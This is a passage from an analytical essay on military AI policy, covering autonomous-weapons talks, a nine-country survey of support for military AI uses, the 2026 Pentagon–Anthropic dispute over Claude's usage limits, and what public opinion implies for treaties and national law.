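Some supporters now want to leave the CCW. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to seek rules elsewhere. Paul Hannon, a veteran of the landmine campaign, commented under Løvold's article that a treaty was still possible, but not through the CCW. A willing government could host a conference. States could also go through the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority and in 2016 called the conference that wrote the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

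If negotiations moved to the Assembly, no single government would have to lead alone. 163 states have already voted there for negotiations, but within the CCW, and some would probably drop out if the Assembly tried to replace it. The expert group next meets from March 1 to 5 and from August 30 to September 3, 2027. A government that wanted to host a separate conference could use these sessions to recruit participants, as supporters of a landmine ban did at the CCW in 1996.

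## What public opinion implies for the rest of military AI

The Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons, but armies also use AI for many other tasks, from analyzing satellite images to suggesting targets. Someone who opposes the weapons may accept all of these uses. If most people accept them, governments can expand military AI with little resistance at home, whether or not the talks produce a treaty.

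### Support for six military uses

The most detailed evidence comes from an online survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, analyzed in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). Between January 28 and March 2, 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adults each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

Respondents in nine countries rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses helped to attack the enemy and three did not, and each group ranged from giving advice to acting without a person. Britain was the least supportive country overall and China the most. The averages below give each country equal weight.

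| Use of AI | Nine countries | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.27 | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 |
| Identifying potential targets for air strikes | 5.05 | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.92 | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
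| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.51 | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 |

The autonomous system came last in every country, and the other five uses scored closer together. Identifying targets for air strikes scored almost as well as disrupting communications, and in Spain and Taiwan slightly better than recommending evacuation routes. Jungherr and colleagues emphasize that people in all nine countries preferred the non-lethal uses. But the autonomous system alone accounts for nearly half of the gap between lethal and non-lethal uses, which suggests that people object much less to AI that helps soldiers kill than to AI that kills on its own.

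The question described the autonomous system as defensive, which probably made it easier to accept. The researchers expect that an offensive weapon would have met more opposition from people who reject autonomous killing on principle.

They also call 3.5 the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, but the midpoint is 4. The mistake does not change their conclusion that average opinion leaned toward acceptance, because every country's average ratings are above 4 except Britain's for the autonomous system. But it makes the lean look larger. In Germany (4.15) and Finland (4.22), the average rating of the autonomous system was close to neutral.

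Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Germans strongly agreed that machines should never decide about life and death without human control (6.17 out of 7 on average), yet they rated a system that does this slightly favorably. They may have pictured a weapon that shoots down missiles, although the question mentioned enemy units. Or they may have agreed with the principle in one question and forgotten it by another, which would suggest that they had not been thinking about it before.

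### What predicts support

Jungherr and colleagues wanted to know why some people support military AI more than others do. Support might depend on people's attitudes toward AI in general, toward machines killing, or toward military power. The researchers used a regression to compare respondents who were alike in their other measured attitudes and in age, gender and education. The table shows how average support for the six uses changed with a one-point increase in each attitude, also measured from 1 to 7.

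| Attitude | Change in support, in points |
|---|---|
| Belief that AI benefits society | +0.45 |
| Hawkishness, or readiness to accept military force | +0.17 |
| Belief that AI is risky for society | +0.10 |
| Confidence in international rules and institutions | +0.10 |
| Principled opposition to autonomous killing | −0.01, possibly by chance |
| Trust in China, Russia and the United States | −0.02 |

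General views of AI were the best predictor of views of its military uses. Someone who rated AI's benefits two points higher than an otherwise similar person would be expected to rate its military uses almost a point higher.

Principled opposition hardly mattered for the six uses together, but it did for the autonomous system. An increase of one standard deviation in opposition, about 1.3 points, lowered support for that system by 0.17 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in perceived benefits raised it by 0.74. The researchers had not planned this comparison. The effect of opposition is surprisingly small, since the statements used to measure it almost describe the weapon. Still, the results show that people who object to autonomous weapons on principle seldom extend the objection to satellite analysis or evacuation planning.

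The researchers had expected people who see more risk in AI to support its military use less, but found the reverse. They suggest that some people may want their own army to have AI before others do because they consider it dangerous, or that people who rate the risks highly see AI as powerful in both good and bad ways. It is also possible that some respondents choose high numbers whatever the question. The researchers had also expected people with more confidence in international rules to support military use less, and the same habit could explain why they did not. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish among these explanations, or show that liking AI causes people to support its military use.

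Other research puts more weight on what AI is used for. Biały and colleagues describe studies in which people welcome AI that assists human work, such as medical diagnosis, but distrust AI that replaces human judgment or threatens civil liberties. The two findings are compatible. Almost everyone may prefer medical AI to military AI, while people who like AI more in general still rate both more highly than others do.

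Only about 5 percent of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. Distrust of Russia was associated with slightly more support in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, but the effect was about a tenth as large as that of perceived benefits.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Military AI received much more public attention in early 2026, when the US Defense Department fell out with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but it still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

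In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, describes what followed. On February 24, Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept such a term within three days, and the company refused on February 26. On March 3, he formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

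The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not be able to limit lawful operations. The Washington Examiner's *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* defends this position and adds that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, so Anthropic had the protection it was asking for. That argument is weaker for autonomous weapons, because no treaty prohibits them and "lawful" use could include them. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons.

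Two courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations and called the measures against Anthropic "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Under the ruling, the Pentagon can stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026), but it can't punish Anthropic for refusing its terms.

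On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, based on how it treated three similar rulings.

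More Americans sided with Anthropic than with the government in their dispute over military use of AI. In a survey for ITIF (2026) on February 25, 53 percent said that AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, while 29 percent wanted companies to give the military full access. Among Republicans, 43 percent favored letting companies set restrictions. Half of those who had heard of the dispute said that penalizing Anthropic was government overreach, and 35 percent said it was necessary for national security. ITIF's press release reports the last two figures as the views of all Americans.

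Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) likewise found that nearly half of voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. The campaign group Demand Progress (2026) surveyed 1,251 likely voters in early March and asked about weapons and surveillance separately. Fifty-three percent thought the government should not be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations, but 66 percent thought it should not be able to do so to analyze Americans' personal data. Concern about surveillance, which could affect respondents themselves, therefore probably explains much of the support for Anthropic's position.

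### Customers and employees

Some people acted on their views. Anthropic's daily sign-ups reached a record in early March, and its paying subscribers had more than doubled since January. Part of this growth may have come before the standoff, and new customers may also have signed up because they liked the product or had just read about it in the news.

OpenAI, which had made its own deal with the Pentagon, met more direct opposition, and public pressure changed the contract within days. According to the website Failure First (2026), the first version contained no explicit limits on surveillance, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, added some on March 3 after a public backlash. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, dismissed the new terms as "weasel words." A photograph in the Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026)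 shows a display that protesters put up against the deal in front of the Capitol on March 6.

The best-known employee protest against military AI came in 2018, when thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyze drone video. Google decided not to renew its contract. Jack Shanahan, the general who had led the project, said in February 2026 that he felt more sympathy for Anthropic's position than he had for Google's. He called Anthropic's limits "reasonable," according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026).

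Engineers and customers can influence a company even if most voters pay no attention, because the company needs their work and money. But the army can still use AI after a company withdraws. Other firms took over the work on Maven, and OpenAI was ready to supply the Pentagon when Anthropic would not.

### Concern about AI and the November elections

Concern about AI in general was widespread by autumn 2026. In September, 73 percent of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Eighty-six percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In an October poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

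Several organizations asked about military AI in February and March, during the Anthropic dispute. This suggests a rise in attention, although it is more direct evidence of interest among pollsters and their sponsors than among the public. The autumn polls were mostly about AI in general. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. The people respondents had in mind might include armies, but also criminals and foreign hackers.

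AI was more prominent in the November midterm elections than in any earlier campaign. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. These problems affect most voters much more directly than targeting software does.

Nearly three-quarters of adults in one poll were concerned for human survival, but AI does not seem to have decided many votes. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI mattered mainly in some local races and ballot measures.

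The elections may still affect policy. Transformer found that campaign groups favoring AI safety did well while the AI industry's groups did poorly, and said strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Even if AI did not decide their own elections, legislators may respond to well-organized groups or to a guess about what voters will care about in 2028. But they could pass a law on chatbots or safety testing without regulating military use.

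### Whether decision makers respond to opinion

Public opinion can influence policy without an election if officials learn what people think and take it into account. Experiments suggest that officials do take it into account, at least in decisions about using force. Chu and Recchia (2022) told members of the British House of Commons about public opinion on a British military presence in the South China Sea, and this information moved the members' preferences toward the public's. Lin-Greenberg (2021) found in an experiment that public opinion also influenced American military officers' advice on whether to use force.

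The result for officers is more surprising because they do not run for election. Elected politicians rarely know how well a targeting system works, so they must rely on officers' advice about military AI. Officers who expect the public to reject a weapon may not ask for it.

Both experiments, however, concerned military operations, not rules for weapons. The news will cover a single decision to carry out an operation, but few people will notice rules for software, which take years to negotiate. The participants also answered a hypothetical question, with no defense contractor, ally or party leader pressing them to decide otherwise. Public opinion could have much less effect on an actual decision about military AI.

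The participants knew what the public thought because a researcher told them. Officials may never look for a poll on an issue the public pays little attention to, so an organization that brings them one might have some influence even if it cannot raise public attention. But opponents could do the same. The results of American polls on autonomous weapons vary so much with their wording that either side could find one to show a legislator.

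### A treaty, rules for targeting aids, or limits at home

A treaty on autonomous lethal force fits public opinion best, because people everywhere accept this use of military AI least and their moral objections focus on it. But the nine-country survey suggests that many would accept an autonomous system that defends against an attack. An instrument from the Geneva mandate would probably have more public support if it prohibited weapons that hunt people but allowed defenses against incoming missiles. Public opinion helps less with the main obstacle, the opposition of governments that expect to benefit from the weapons.

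Rules for targeting aids are a harder case. Hardly any of the evidence suggests that people want to ban these systems, but their acceptance probably depends on assuming that a person will check the AI's output. Respondents could assume this because the survey described AI that identifies "potential" targets or makes suggestions. In practice, that person may have only seconds to decide or may have learned to trust the machine too much. Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that American forces used AI to select targets in the 2026 air strikes on Iran, that it let them hit an unprecedented number of targets, and that civilians died.

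Governments could require enough time for a real check of each suggested target, a named officer who answers for each strike, and records that investigators can read afterward. Such rules would make targeting aids work more as the survey described them. They would also be less restrictive than a ban, since armies could keep the software. But these ratings don't show how strongly the public would support such rules, and technical rules of this kind are hard to campaign for. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon did not address the issue, because the company's two prohibitions covered fully autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, not software that suggests targets to a person.

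Limits set by companies have majority support in American polls and can take effect at once, but a government can easily avoid them by choosing a less restrictive supplier, as the Pentagon did, or by building its own model. The public may also be uncomfortable relying on companies for long. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who back a company against the Pentagon may trust it only slightly more than they trust the government.

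Schneier and Sanders (2026) conclude in *Anthropic and the Pentagon* that legislators should pass laws restricting military uses the public finds unacceptable. The think tank ITIF similarly argues that standoffs between the Pentagon and single firms should not decide such questions. A law would apply to every supplier and to the army's own software. It would also last longer than a contract, although a later Congress could repeal it. Its main weakness is that it would bind only one country, and Americans become more willing to build autonomous weapons when they hear that others are doing so.

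For the United States, national law seems the most practical of these options in the near term. It doesn't require Russia's consent or a company willing to lose contracts, and it could cover targeting aids as well as autonomous weapons. But President Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto, and his administration has fought a company over much the same limits.

### How free permissive opinion leaves governments

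Political scientists call it a "permissive consensus" when the public broadly accepts what its leaders decide. Jungherr and colleagues think opinion on military AI comes close to this, with autonomous killing as the main exception. On this reading, a defense ministry can buy AI for intelligence, planning and targeting without much political risk, as long as a person appears to make the final decision. Opinion differs little between countries, which supports this view because a government that looks abroad will find no public that firmly rejects these uses.

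The argument is strong for now. Average support was above the midpoint for five of the six uses in every country, and the people who objected to autonomous weapons on principle mostly did not object to the other uses. Even the Anthropic dispute, which put military AI on the front pages, was about the two uses the public likes least.

But many people have not formed an opinion. Respondents could answer "cannot assess," and 28.5 percent of those in France did so for all six uses, compared with 6.6 percent in China. Only 567 of the 1,000 French respondents rated every use.

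People who gave no rating were also more likely to oppose autonomous weapons on principle and to see few benefits in AI. Because the averages exclude them, the public probably looks somewhat more permissive than it is. The main results about who supports military AI stayed the same when the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, but such estimates cannot show how these people would answer after hearing a real debate.

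The link with general views of AI is another reason to expect support for military AI to change. If people support military AI partly because they think AI is useful, disappointment with AI at work or at school could weaken that support, even if nothing changes in the armed forces. If the link is causal and Britons came to rate AI's benefits one point lower, their support for AI that suggests attack options could fall from 4.45 to about 4.0, which is neutral. Quinnipiac found in September that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That share had changed little since March, so general views of AI were not worsening in the United States.

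The public might turn against targeting aids after a strike in which software picked the wrong building, or want more of them during a war against an enemy with better software.
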